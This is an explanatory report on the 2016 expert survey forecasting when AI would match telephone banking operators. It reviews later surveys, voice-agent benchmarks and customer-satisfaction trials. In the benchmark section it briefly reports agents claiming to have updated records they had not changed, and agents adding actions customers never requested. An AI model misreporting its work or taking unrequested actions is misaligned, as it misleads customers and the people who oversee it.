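# The 2016 expert forecast that AI would match human telephone banking operators

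## What did the survey ask, and what date did the researchers give?

In 2016, researchers asked machine learning specialists how long it would take before AI could do the work of human telephone banking operators. Their combined answer was 8.2 years, which put the date in the summer of 2024. These operators check who is calling, answer questions about accounts, and carry out requests such as replacing a lost card. At many banks, callers first go through an automated menu, called interactive voice response (IVR), which they use by pressing keys or speaking set phrases.

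The question was part of the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research project on the future effects of AI, ran it with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report contacting 1,634 researchers who had papers at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 of them (21%) responded. Much of the survey concerned human-level AI, but it also had 32 questions on narrower tasks, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. Each person received four of the 32 at random, so only 31 people answered the phone banking question. They were selected for their machine learning publications, not for knowledge of call centres, though some may have had it.

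### The wording of the task

The AI must provide phone banking "as well as human operators can, without annoying customers more than humans". The work includes "many one-off tasks". The full question, printed in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), gives the examples of helping a customer order a replacement card and explaining how to use part of the bank's website.

The wording mentions annoyance but no other fault. An AI that sent a new card to the wrong address would presumably still fail, because a competent operator would not do that, so "as well as" covers accuracy. The wording also leaves out cost, whereas the survey's definition of human-level AI required machines to do every task "better and more cheaply" than people. For phone banking, an expensive system that only matched the operators would be enough.

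It is unclear from the wording whether the AI must match an average operator or a good one at a bank that trains its staff well. It is also unclear which calls it must handle. Both examples are mild, but operators also speak to customers who dispute a payment or whose mother has just died and left an account behind. A respondent who pictured those calls would probably have named a later date than one who pictured lost cards. The phrase about one-off tasks suggests that an AI confined to the ten most common requests would fall short, though how far beyond them it has to go is unclear. Annoyance could be measured by complaints, ratings after the call or how many callers hang up, and these measures may give different results. Finding a machine on the line may irritate some people, while others may be glad not to have waited in a queue, and it is unclear whether the queue counts.

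The researchers defined a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it in less than a year. Respondents were to ignore whether any lab would choose to, so a bank's distrust of the technology has no bearing on the date. The definition doesn't require a product either. If phone banking became feasible in August 2024, the first working system might have appeared in August 2025, or never. The forecast is therefore easier to confirm than to refute, because a working system proves feasibility, while the lack of one proves little unless a strong lab tried and failed.

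The label "Telephone Banking Operator" in the 2017 paper's chart can mislead because it sounds like a job. The survey had separate questions about whole occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, and phone banking was not one of them. AI Impacts warns readers about this kind of confusion and adds that a narrow task should become feasible well before an occupation with a similar name.

### Two ways of asking, two different answers

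Respondents gave their forecasts in one of two forms, which are logically two ways of measuring the same belief. In the fixed-probabilities framing, they gave the number of years until the task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years framing, they gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

For phone banking, the median answers in the first framing were 3, 6 and 10 years, or 2019, 2022 and 2026. In the second framing, the medians were 40% within 10 years, 75% within 20 and 99% within 50. So one group of researchers put the chance that AI could do the job by 2026 at 90%, while another group from the same pool, asked about the same task, put it at 40%.

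Each group had only about fifteen people, so luck may account for some of the gap. It can hardly account for all of it, because something similar happened on many other tasks. Six of the 32 had a 90% date of exactly ten years in the first framing. For those six, the median chance within ten years in the second framing ran from 40% to 70%, and phone banking sat at the bottom of that range, level with a task about learning Atari games quickly. In a blog post, Grace (2017) counted 28 tasks that the median respondent thought more likely than not within ten years under one framing, and 16 under the other. Phone banking is one of the twelve that change sides. She concluded that the guesses were probably not very reliable, though better than nothing. (In the same post she described phone banking as already on its way out as human work, which gives some idea of how near it looked in 2017.)

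### From 31 answers to one date

To get a single date, Grace and colleagues first fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three numbers by least squares, choosing the curve with the smallest total squared distance from those points. They then averaged all the curves, year by year, and found the year in which the averaged curve reached 50%. They included both framings because the forecasting literature offered no clear guidance on which is more accurate. The "median" of 8.2 years in their table is the point at which the averaged curve reached 50%, not the middle respondent's answer.

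A gamma curve has two settings, a shape and a scale. When the shape is a whole number, the curve describes the wait for that many steps to happen one after another, where each step takes a random time and the scale is the average time per step. An example with two invented respondents shows what the averaging does. Each respondent gives the median answers from one framing.

The first forecast gives a 10% chance within 3 years, 50% within 6 and 90% within 10. A gamma curve with shape 5 and scale 1.27 fits this closely, giving 9%, 51% and 89%. The second forecast gives a 40% chance within 10 years, 75% within 20 and 99% within 50. A gamma curve with shape 2 and scale 7.3 gives 40%, 76% and 99%. On this curve, the chance by year t is 1 − (1 + t/7.3) × e^(−t/7.3), which at 10 years is 1 − 2.37 × 0.254, or 0.40.

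| Years after mid-2016 | First respondent | Second respondent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 6% | 8% |
| 6 | 51% | 20% | 35% |
| 7.7 | 72% | 28% | 50% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% | 65% |
| 20 | over 99% | 76% | 88% |

The first respondent's forecast reaches 50% after 5.9 years, in 2022, and the second's after 12.2 years, in 2028. The average of the two forecasts reaches 50% at about 7.7 years, close to the published 8.2. At that point, the first respondent is fairly confident that the task is already feasible, while the second is fairly confident that it is not. The averaged curve is also wide, with its middle half running from about 5 to 13 years, or from 2021 to 2029.

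Counting 8.2 years from the days the survey was open gives a date between mid-July and early September 2024, though the decimal place suggests more precision than the method can support. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, recomputed the 2016 answers with a different rule, citing evidence that it is more accurate. They drew one curve using the median shape and median scale across respondents. For the task of beating professional game testers at every Atari game, this moved the forecast from the published 8.8 years, or early 2025, to late 2033.

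Applying that rule to the two invented respondents gives a shape of 3.5, a scale of 4.3, and a 50% date 13.6 years out, later than either person's own 50% date. The rule works poorly with only two people, so 13.6 years is not a rival forecast for phone banking. But the "summer 2024" date does depend partly on how the researchers did the averaging.

### The same question in later surveys

Researchers have put the phone banking question to their colleagues again since 2016, and the date has moved back.

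The first repeat of the survey, in 2019, provides little evidence about phone banking. Zhang and colleagues reused 18 of the 32 tasks for new respondents, but asked when each would be "achieved and made public" instead of when it would be feasible. The new wording is easier to check but sets a stricter test, so a later date in 2019 would not necessarily mean that respondents had become more pessimistic. They also gave returning respondents from 2016 the same tasks as before, which would have included phone banking for any of the original 31 who took part again. Only 41 returning respondents supplied usable task forecasts. With four of the 32 tasks each, about five of them would have been asked about phone banking, too few to give a reliable date. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) treats much of the 2019 data as not directly comparable because the wording changed.

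The 2022 survey returned to the original form. It ran from June to August and drew 738 responses, again from authors at the NIPS (by then NeurIPS) and ICML conferences. In his June 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander compares the two surveys in a table, which lists the even-odds date for phone banking as 2022 in the first survey and 2027 in the second. The 2022 date is based on the six-year median from the fixed-probabilities framing, so it is about two years earlier than the aggregate date.

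In October 2023 the survey grew to 2,778 respondents from six venues, with around 250 estimates for each task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) ranks the tasks in a chart from soonest to latest. Phone banking falls between building a payment website and fine-tuning a language model. Both were forecast to reach even odds by 2028, so phone banking was too. Between 2022 and 2023 the answers in the fixed-probabilities framing shortened by about 1.2 years, but the confidence interval runs from 0.7 years longer to 3.1 years shorter, so this may be noise. The even-odds dates differed by a similar amount, 1.3 years, between authors at the two original conferences and those at the four added venues.

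By 2023, then, ChatGPT had been public for almost a year, and researchers still expected phone banking to be some years off.

### Two early grades

Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, reviewed all 32 tasks in February 2023 and judged that ten had been achieved, but not phone banking. Alexander also listed phone banking as unmet that June, when his 2022 date for it had passed but the aggregate date was still a year away.

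The miss lowered the researchers' score only slightly because of how Levermore scored the forecasts. He wanted to know which tasks had been feasible, and building a system for a feasible task may take a year, so he compared systems that labs had made public by February 2023 with forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey. When a date fell between two forecast points, he used the lower probability instead of fitting a curve. Phone banking had a 10% chance at 3 years and 50% at 6, so he scored it as a 10% forecast at 5.5 years.

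A straight line between those two points gives 43%, and the first invented respondent's curve gives 44%. Levermore used the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, with 0 for a perfect forecast. For something that did not happen, a 10% forecast scores 0.01 and a 44% forecast scores 0.19. Levermore says the rounding penalises the experts unfairly, which is right for tasks that had happened, but for a task that had not, it makes their forecast look better than it was. Phone banking is only one task in 32, so this doesn't change his overall score of 0.21 by much, but his result is weak evidence that the researchers had judged this task well.

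Alexander was more interested in why the dates moved. He starts from Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always seem to put it about thirty years away. He suggests that survey respondents may do something similar with smaller tasks, giving the same number of years whenever they are asked because it sounds reasonable for a problem that is hard but not hopeless. If so, each date should be six years later in a survey taken six years later. If respondents instead had settled views and learned nothing new, the dates should not move. Across the 32 tasks, the median change was three years later, halfway between the two predictions, while the date for phone banking moved five years later.

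That seems to make phone banking one of the better examples of Alexander's pattern, and his table gives another reason to think so. Sixteen of the 32 tasks have the same date in the 2022 survey, 2027, a round five years after the survey. One of them is playing poker well enough to win the World Series, which Alexander counts as achieved in 2019. The 2027 date for phone banking therefore probably reflects very little thought about that particular task.

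Ordinary updating could explain about two of the five years of slip, though. A forecaster who gave even odds for 2022 ought to name a later date if the task was still not feasible by then. On the first invented respondent's curve, the new even-odds point after six years without success would be about two years later, in 2024. The other three years could reflect Alexander's habit, real pessimism about voice systems, or the fact that nearly all the respondents in 2022 were new. The aggregate dates also moved less than the medians did, from the summer of 2024 to 2028 at the latest, which is at most about four years in the seven between the first survey and the third.

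The 2016 answers also clustered, with fifteen of the 32 tasks at exactly ten years. Phone banking was instead at six years, the ninth soonest, which suggests that the few people who answered had at least some opinion about this task in particular.

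## Can AI now do a phone banking operator's work?

One of the survey's two examples is a customer who needs a replacement card. Suppose she calls her bank from a bus stop because her wallet is missing. The operator has to hear her over the traffic, check that she is the account holder, find the bank's rule for lost cards, make the change in its systems, and tell her what happens next. An operator who gets stuck transfers the call to a colleague.

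Finding the rule can be the hardest step, even though it looks easy. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a test case in which a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card. The rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it instead. In another of the paper's examples, a customer waits until the agent has frozen three debit cards, then mentions that one has turned up in a jacket pocket.

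### From phone menus to voice agents

With an IVR menu, the caller does most of the sorting by pressing one key for cards and another for lost or stolen. The menu only has to recognise key presses, and it checks identity with an account number, which may well be in the missing wallet, and a PIN. Programmers have set the rule for each branch in advance. This works for cancelling a single card, but the menu has no branch for a caller who has lost her wallet and still has one card in her jacket pocket, so she asks for an operator and waits.

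The assistants of the 2010s let callers use their own words. A speech recogniser turned the sentence into text, and a classifier matched the text to one of a fixed list of requests, which engineers call intents. For the "lost card" intent, the assistant asked questions until it had the details it needed, such as which card and which address, and then ran a script. For each new intent, developers had to collect example sentences, write another script and connect it to the bank's systems, which was worth doing only for common requests. A caller who had lost three cards, found one and was flying abroad in the morning would get the ordinary lost-card script or be told that the assistant couldn't help. These assistants were therefore weakest on the "many one-off tasks" in the survey question.

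Developers give a voice agent's language model the bank's policies as text and a set of tools, which are commands such as "look up account" or "cancel card". At each turn, the model chooses the next step without a list of intents, even when a caller has a combination of problems that nobody planned for.

Developers build voice agents in two main ways. One is a chain in which a speech recogniser transcribes the caller's words, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it out. The developer can use any text model, but the transcript loses the caller's tone, and the language model may treat a misheard name as correct. The other is a speech-to-speech model, which takes in sound and produces sound with no transcript in between. Many of these models can listen while they speak. Some newer systems combine the two designs. GPT-Live-1, which OpenAI opened to developers in September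 2026, holds the conversation itself and can pass harder reasoning and actions to a second model, as OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* explains.

### Why a call is harder than a chat

Delay matters much more on the phone. A person typing to a chatbot will barely notice a three-second pause, but a caller may wonder if the line has dropped. In a chain, the agent can start talking once the language model has finished its first sentence, so LiveKit's *Benchmarks* counts the time until then as the delay callers experience. Longer reasoning tends to improve the answer but lengthen the delay. StepAudio 3 Realtime is an extreme case in *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the Chinese edition of the testing firm Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for speech models. It gets 99.7% of spoken reasoning questions right but takes almost nine seconds to start answering. Grok Voice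 3.0 gets 98.5% and starts in 0.8 seconds, so the trade-off is no longer severe for the best models.

Callers also cough, murmur "mm-hmm" and talk to whoever is next to them. The agent should keep talking through these sounds but stop when the caller interrupts. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three speech-to-speech models released between December 2025 and February 2026. OpenAI's model always responded when it should have, but it ignored only 6% of the coughs, murmurs and asides. xAI's model cut in before the caller had finished on 84% of turns, and Google's left nearly a third of turns unanswered.

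The researchers also added one difficulty at a time to simulated calls to a shop. On average, background noise lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points and accents lowered it by 10. The effect of accents ranged from 1 point for Google's model to 18 points for xAI's. The accents came from a speech synthesiser, so these figures are only a rough guide to how real speakers would fare.

Agents had most of their trouble checking the caller's identity. They got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them letter by letter, and then could do nothing else on the call. Artificial Analysis now tests this step separately. Its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes the τ-Entity test, in which an agent rings a customer to collect one missing detail. The agent passes only if it records the detail correctly on a normal line, on a very noisy one, and with heavily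 distorted speech.

Voice cloning adds a different problem. Some banks have accepted a customer's voice as a password, but software can now copy a voice from a short recording, so a match proves less than it used to. A human operator is hardly better placed, since a good copy can fool people too. In both cases the bank can move the check outside the conversation, for example with a code sent to the customer's phone. That probably helps the AI, because six digits are easier to hear correctly than an unfamiliar surname. (The simulated callers in these tests all have synthetic voices, so an agent that refused to serve one would score zero.)

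### The tests closest to phone banking

Sierra, a company that sells AI agents for customer service, makes the most relevant family of tests. In the first, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), one language model played a customer, by text, and another played the agent for a shop or an airline. The agent had a policy document and tools for changing a database. At the end, scoring software compared the database with the correct final state, so an agent that said it had changed an order but hadn't would fail. The paper came out in June 2024, just as the survey's forecast was falling due, and GPT-4o completed fewer than half the tasks.

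A later version added a telecoms company whose customers must do some of the work on their own phones while the agent guides them. According to *DuplexWorld* (2026), success fell by 18 to 25 points when agents had to guide a customer instead of acting alone. The survey's other example, explaining how to use part of the bank's website, is similar, so it may be harder for AI than replacing a card.

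τ-Voice turns 278 of these shop, airline and telecoms tasks into phone calls. A language model writes the caller's lines, a synthesiser speaks them, and the software adds street noise, barking dogs and the poor sound of a phone line. The simulated caller reads a transcript of the agent's speech instead of listening to it. It also has a perfect memory and, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge, more patience than a real person.

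Unlike those tasks, the 97 in Shi and colleagues' test, τ-Banking, all involve a bank. The customer communicates by text. The agent starts without the bank's rules and has to search 698 documents for them. The average task draws on about 19 documents and takes 9.5 actions, and the longest takes 33. Many of the commands appear only in the documents, so an agent that misses the right page can't carry out the request. Artificial Analysis has turned these tasks into phone calls, but its methodology page gives no scores.

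Only one of the tests used real people as callers. In Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), paid participants spoke to pairs of agents without knowing which models they were. In 15 of the scenarios, the agent had to carry out a task, such as booking a dental check-up or ordering two pizzas for under $45.

The table compares the best results at each test's release with the newest results. The newest text scores come from two Sierra posts of May 2026, *𝜏-voice* and *𝜏-knowledge*, and the newest voice scores come from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in late November.

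| Test | Customer | Best score at launch | Newest best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Simulated, text | Under 50%, GPT-4o (June 2024) | About 85%, GPT-5.2 and two others (May 2026) |
| τ-Voice | Simulated, voice | 38%, xAI's Grok voice agent (March 2026) | 79.9%, Phonic 1 (November 2026) |
| τ-Banking | Simulated, text | 25.5%, GPT-5.2 (March 2026) | 37.4%, GPT-5.5 (May 2026) |
| Speech Agent Arena | Real people, voice | 94.7%, Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 (August 2026) | 94.8%, Grok Voice 3.0 (November 2026) |

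Scores on τ-Voice have risen, but the exact size of the rise is uncertain. Artificial Analysis labels its newest scores as version 2.0 of the test, which it says is not comparable with version 1.0. Yet two older models on its chart have the same scores that *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reported for them in May, so some of the figures may come from the earlier version. Results also depend on who runs the test. Sierra scored Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 at 67%, while Artificial Analysis scored it at 52.1%.

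The differences between the rows mostly reflect the difficulty of the tasks. Gemini 3.8 Live succeeds on 93.2% of the Arena's calls with real people but only 30.1% of the τ-Voice calls. Booking a dentist takes a couple of facts and one action, whereas a τ-Voice customer may want to return one item, exchange another and then have a change of mind. A simple lost-card call is probably closer to the dentist. The call about the wallet and the jacket pocket comes from τ-Banking, where the best published score is below 40%. (That score is also several months old, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so it is probably too low for today's models.)

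Two other tests put the best systems between those extremes. EVA-Bench, from the software company ServiceNow, has more than 200 spoken workplace scenarios. Hugging Face's *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)* explains that it scores accuracy separately from the caller's experience. Grok Voice 3.0 has the highest accuracy score, 74%, according to *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google* (Riley, 2026). *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems on 555 customer-management tasks, with strict checks on what each agent did and what it left alone. The systems scored from 64% to 84%.

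### How much does speech cost?

τ-Voice uses the same tasks, tools and scoring as the text version, so comparing their results shows how much worse AI systems perform when they have to talk. In March 2026, GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks by text, while the best voice model completed 51% on a clear line with American accents and 38% in realistic conditions. By May, Sierra put the best voice model at 67%, with text still at about 85%. Phonic 1's 79.9% would nearly close the gap, if the scores are comparable and text models have not improved since.

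Mishearing explains only part of why voice models do worse than text models. Ray and colleagues had two people review 91 failed calls and find the first serious mistake in each. One group of calls involved tasks that text models could do but most voice models failed even on a clear line. In that group, the agents made 13 logic errors and 10 transcription errors. Some agents also reported work they had not done. One told a customer that it had updated a shipping address when it had not changed the database. Sierra credits the largest gain, 29 points in about two months, to an xAI voice model that reasons before it replies. This fits with the logic errors, since callers are waiting for a reply, which gives a voice model less time to reason than a text model.

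### Getting it right every time

Yao and colleagues also introduced a stricter measure, which counts a task only if the agent succeeds on every one of several attempts. Two agents that each succeed on 80% of attempts can score differently on this measure. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, its chance of succeeding four times in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%, so its score falls by about half. If an agent always succeeds on eight tasks out of ten and always fails on the other two, its score stays at 80%.

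Both agents would fail on the same share of calls, but a bank would much prefer the second. The bank could find the two kinds of call that always fail and send them to human operators. With the first agent, any lost-card call might fail, so the bank wouldn't know which ones to send.

GPT-5.5's results on τ-Banking are closer to the second pattern. If it had the same 37.4% chance of success on every task, it would get only 2% of them right four times out of four, but Sierra reports 20.6%. So it handles about a fifth of the tasks fairly reliably, and many of the others are probably beyond it. Sierra also found that many models do what the customer needs and then add something the customer didn't ask for, such as filing a fraud dispute along with the order for a new card, which would matter in the lost-card call. In October 2026, *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026)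 presented a Microsoft test that checks for twenty successes in a row.

### The missing human operators

The survey's standard is relative to human operators, but none of these tests reports a score for them. The closest evidence comes from Shi and colleagues, who had two reviewers work through each task by hand to check that the documents and tools were sufficient. Neither reviewer had written the tasks. This shows that a careful person with the right documents open can do the work. An operator in the middle of a shift, with more and more callers waiting, would presumably do worse.

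The human score on τ-Banking is hard to estimate because banks don't usually publish how often their operators make mistakes. If an operator gets each action right 99% of the time, a task with 9.5 actions comes out entirely right 91% of the time. At 98% per action, the figure is 83%. These per-action rates are invented, and real operators can notice a slip and correct it, but the human score would almost certainly be below 100%. It would almost certainly also be well above 37%, because banks would otherwise be overwhelmed with complaints.

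Errors in the tests might also lower human scores. A Princeton University page, *Benchmark*, lists faults in the original airline tasks, including answer keys that cancel flights against the airline's policy. An operator who followed the policy would have failed those tasks. Sierra included corrections in its March 2026 release, *𝜏³-Bench*.

Figures from real call centres also lack a human comparison. At Starlink, the satellite internet company, Grok Voice answers about 20,000 customer calls a day, and its developer told Riley that it resolves roughly 70% of them without a human. That may be closer to a containment rate (the share of calls that never reach a person) than a resolution rate (the share in which the customer's problem was solved). There is no figure for what Starlink's human staff would achieve on the same calls.

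### Could a leading lab build it within a year?

Since the survey asked only about feasibility, the scores above look like a lower limit on what AI can do. τ-Banking tests general-purpose models that first see the bank's rules during the call, whereas a human operator gets weeks of training and has usually dealt with hundreds of lost cards. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents that learn from feedback on earlier work, and it uses τ-Banking because the tasks depend heavily on knowledge the model does not already have. A lab that wanted to automate phone banking could train a model on one bank's calls, rewrite the bank's muddled documents and add checks before any risky action. Even without such a project, the best τ-Voice score more than doubled during 2026.

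Some of this progress should be treated with caution, because τ-bench is well known and labs may have prepared their models for this kind of test. Real callers are also less patient and more confused than simulated ones. Even when Shi and colleagues gave the models exactly the documents they needed, the best score at launch was only about 40%. Tidying up the documents would not have been enough, because the models also misapplied rules they had been given.

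The argument from feasibility seems strong enough for the ordinary lost-card call. Agents already succeed on about 95% of simple calls with real people, and a year of work on one bank's procedures should fix many of the remaining failures. The argument is weaker for the full range of an operator's calls, because it relies on gains that nobody has yet shown on banking tasks. It is weaker still if the starting date is 2024. A lab that started that summer would have had to finish by the summer of 2025, and in August 2025 the best voice model in Sierra's records scored 30% on τ-Voice.

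A bank could settle much of the uncertainty about whether today's AI systems match human operators by having a few dozen of its operators take the 97 τ-Banking calls, with the same documents and scoring as the AI systems.

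## Do callers find AI more annoying than human operators?

To meet the survey's definition, the AI also had to annoy customers no more than human operators do. Someone who rings about a lost card might find an AI annoying because it converses badly, because it fails to replace the card, or just because it is a machine. Engineers can improve the first two, but a caller who dislikes talking to machines might still be annoyed by a flawless AI.

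No randomised trial seems to have compared voice AI with human operators on incoming bank calls. The closest evidence comes from sales calls, debt collection, job interviews and an online marketplace's text chats.

### Voice bots before language models

*Machines vs. Humans*, published in 2019, reports an experiment on how customers respond when they know a caller is a machine. A lender called more than 6,200 customers to offer them a loan renewal, randomly assigning each to a human or a scripted chatbot. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a machine, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the start, purchases fell by about 80%. The chatbot was equally competent either way, so the fall must have come from customers knowing it was a machine. They were curt with the disclosed chatbot and thought it less knowledgeable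 and less empathetic, though customers with earlier experience of AI reacted less strongly.

Lost sales are only indirect evidence of annoyance. A customer may turn down a loan from a machine simply because a machine is easier to refuse than a polite person.

The effect was much smaller in the experiment behind *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, in which a truck-sharing platform's chatbot called 11,000 drivers. Disclosure cut the response rate by 11% and made drivers more likely to hang up, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler, the business school of one of the researchers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one is for purchases and the other is for responses. But the calls presumably concerned paid work, and people probably put up with a machine more readily when they want something from it, as a bank customer who needs a new card would.

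*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied debt collection at a Chinese online lender between 2021 and 2023. The lender's AI had an obviously synthetic voice, sorted what borrowers said into seven categories, and answered from scripts. Each month the lender randomly selected 10% of the larger debts whose borrowers had fallen behind for a second time. Humans called half of these borrowers throughout, while the AI called the other half for four days before humans took over. By the end of those four days, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than the humans had.

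Borrowers were about as likely to hang up in the first ten seconds on a human as on the AI, so the synthetic voice didn't put them off immediately. But the AI's conversations were about 31 seconds shorter. If a borrower shouted or complained about annoying calls, the AI had no category for the response and ended the conversation. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to miss each of their next twelve monthly payments. Choi and colleagues describe this as alienation from the company, but they cannot rule out that an equally ineffective human caller would have had the same effect.

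Repayment is an odd measure of annoyance. The humans did better partly because they extracted promises that felt binding, which may well have made them more annoying than the AI. The result also depends on the system. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two other randomised experiments on loan collection, in which undisclosed AI outperformed human workers by 49% to 94% when it displayed an emotion that suited the situation.

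Only one of these older studies involved customers who had called for help. *Voice‐based AI in call center customer service* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) examined a large telecoms company that replaced its IVR menu with a voice AI. Callers' demand for human operators rose temporarily after the change. But the study compared the AI with a menu, so it doesn't show whether callers found the AI more annoying than a person.

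### Two trials with language models

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes a newer experiment with a voice agent that used a language model, of the kind a bank might install today. The experiment was run with a recruitment firm in the Philippines that was hiring customer service staff. Between March and June 2025, the firm randomly assigned about 67,000 applications to an interview with a human, an interview with an AI that identified itself as an AI at the start, or a choice between the two.

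Afterwards, applicants rated how likely they were to recommend the firm, from 1 to 10. The average was 8.97 after an AI interview and 8.84 after a human one. The p-value of 0.25 implies a 95% range for the difference from about 0.1 points in the humans' favour to about 0.35 in the AI's. Applicants found AI and human interviews about equally stressful and comfortable, but they found the AI less natural.

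This is close to what the survey asked for, but only 14% of the applicants invited to give ratings did so. Technical faults disrupted 7% of the AI interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to go on talking to a machine. Those who refused may have been unlikely to fill in a rating form. If none of them did, and their average rating would have been below about 6.4, including them would put the AI's average rating below the humans'. The ratings of human interviewers may also be missing some unhappy applicants, since recruiters cut more interviews short.

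When applicants had a choice, 78% chose the AI interviewer. The firm's procedure may have raised that share, because the AI called anyone who had not chosen in time, explained how it worked and then asked them to choose. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* notes that applicants could also book an AI interview sooner. The job was easier than phone banking in one important way, because the AI had to ask questions and follow up on the answers but did not have to solve a problem for the applicant.

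The second trial did involve customers with problems, though they typed instead of calling. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied customer service at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. Alibaba randomly chose 302 workers to supervise an AI agent on standardised requests, while 345 others handled every chat themselves. The trial ran from 15 to 31 August 2024, around when the survey had forecast that AI would match human telephone banking operators.

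For the standardised requests, customers' ratings were 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale when the AI was involved, but customers were no more likely to come back about the same problem within a week. In about a third of the AI's chats, no human stepped in. These chats were 65% shorter than similar ones that humans handled and just as unlikely to lead to a repeat contact, but their ratings were 0.86 points lower, a large gap given that the average rating across all chats was 3.57.

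Alibaba had also selected these requests as suitable for its AI, and they made up less than a tenth of all chats. Even on these easy cases, customers clearly liked the AI less than Alibaba's gig workers in the month of the forecast. Alibaba may not have been using the best system that a leading lab could have built, and voice agents have improved a great deal since. But the trial is the best evidence from that month, and it counts against the forecast.

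### Bad conversation or unsolved problems?

Because repeat contacts did not rise, Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the AI's style of communication. That seems plausible, although some customers may have given up instead of getting in touch again, and others may have disliked dealing with an AI however well it wrote.

An AI's attempt to sound friendly can make a conversation worse. In an online experiment reported in *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026), 386 people read a scripted dialogue between a customer and an AI. Average satisfaction was 5.79 without small talk and 4.91 with it. Reading a script is not much like making a call, but the finding suggests that a bank shouldn't expect callers to like its AI more for being as chatty as a human operator.

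Unsolved problems are harder to detect from ratings, since customers may not discover them until later. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), simulated callers said they had got what they wanted on 2,072 calls, but on 54% of those the agent had not made the right changes. A real customer would end such a call satisfied and become annoyed later, for example when a card hadn't arrived after a week. A rating taken straight after the call would therefore overrate an AI that was polite but didn't solve the problem. It would also overrate a careless human, so a fair comparison needs a second measure some days later.

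The Taobao trial also shows how the two causes reinforce each other. When the software detected that a request was beyond the AI and passed it to a human, ratings were about the same as for chats handled entirely by humans, even though the chats took 19% longer. When it transferred the chat only after the customer had become frustrated, ratings were 0.93 points lower and repeat contacts rose by 6 points. By then the human supervisors were also making less effort, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Early handovers would reduce annoyance at a bank, but an AI that hands over the difficult calls is not doing the operator's whole job.

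Calls to human operators can be annoying too. Deloitte, which surveyed 100 US bank customers in 2026, describes a common pattern in which callers explain a problem, get transferred and have to explain it again. An AI that handled the whole request would spare them the repetition.

### Does disliking machines count?

If some callers are annoyed only because they know they are talking to a machine, it is unclear whether the AI fails the survey's test.

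The case for ignoring this kind of annoyance is that the survey was about technical feasibility, and its respondents had no special insight into whether the public would come to accept machines on the phone. Counting mere dislike would also be a strange way to measure progress in AI, because an AI that handled every call perfectly might fail at first and pass ten years later only because people had got used to it.

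However, the wording makes no exception for unreasonable annoyance, so a customer who resents the machine still counts as more annoyed. A bank cannot easily avoid the problem by hiding the AI, because some places, including California, require disclosure. For this reason, *Selling in the Wild* (2026), which tested an AI sales agent against human staff on twenty websites, compares a disclosed AI with named humans, the two options that a business can actually deploy.

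The plain wording seems the better guide, so this annoyance should count, though it need not be decisive. The AI in the job interviews said it was an AI at the start and still got ratings as good as the recruiters'. This suggests that the 80% fall in loan sales is a poor guide to how people treat a capable AI on a call they want to have.

### What customers say they want

Surveys give a more negative picture than the interviews do. Gartner (2026), a research firm, surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026. Half said that generative AI made their dealings with companies easier, but 87% called it essential that a company using it also offer a way to reach a human. When TD Bank surveyed more than 2,500 Americans, 81% wanted some human involvement in a support call to their bank (CX Dive, 2026). But only 39% wanted a human straight away, and the other 42% would have the AI gather information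 before a human took over, according to American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice*.

The consultancy Metrigy tried to separate distrust of the AI's abilities from dislike of dealing with a machine. It found that 84.9% of consumers preferred a human agent, and that 80.1% still did when assured that either would solve the problem. If respondents believed that assurance, distrust of the AI's abilities explains very little of the preference. But respondents who have had years of frustration with chatbots may not have believed it.

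These survey answers deserve less weight than ratings after comparable calls, partly because people have to imagine the AI, and many will think of the last phone menu that misunderstood them. In a randomised trial, similar groups of people rate a conversation they have just had. Predictions about AI conversations can also be badly wrong. When Jabarian and Henkel asked the firm's recruiters what they expected, 61% thought the AI's interviews would be of lower quality. People can also prefer a human without being annoyed by the alternative, just as plenty of people would rather speak to a person but are content to use a cash machine.

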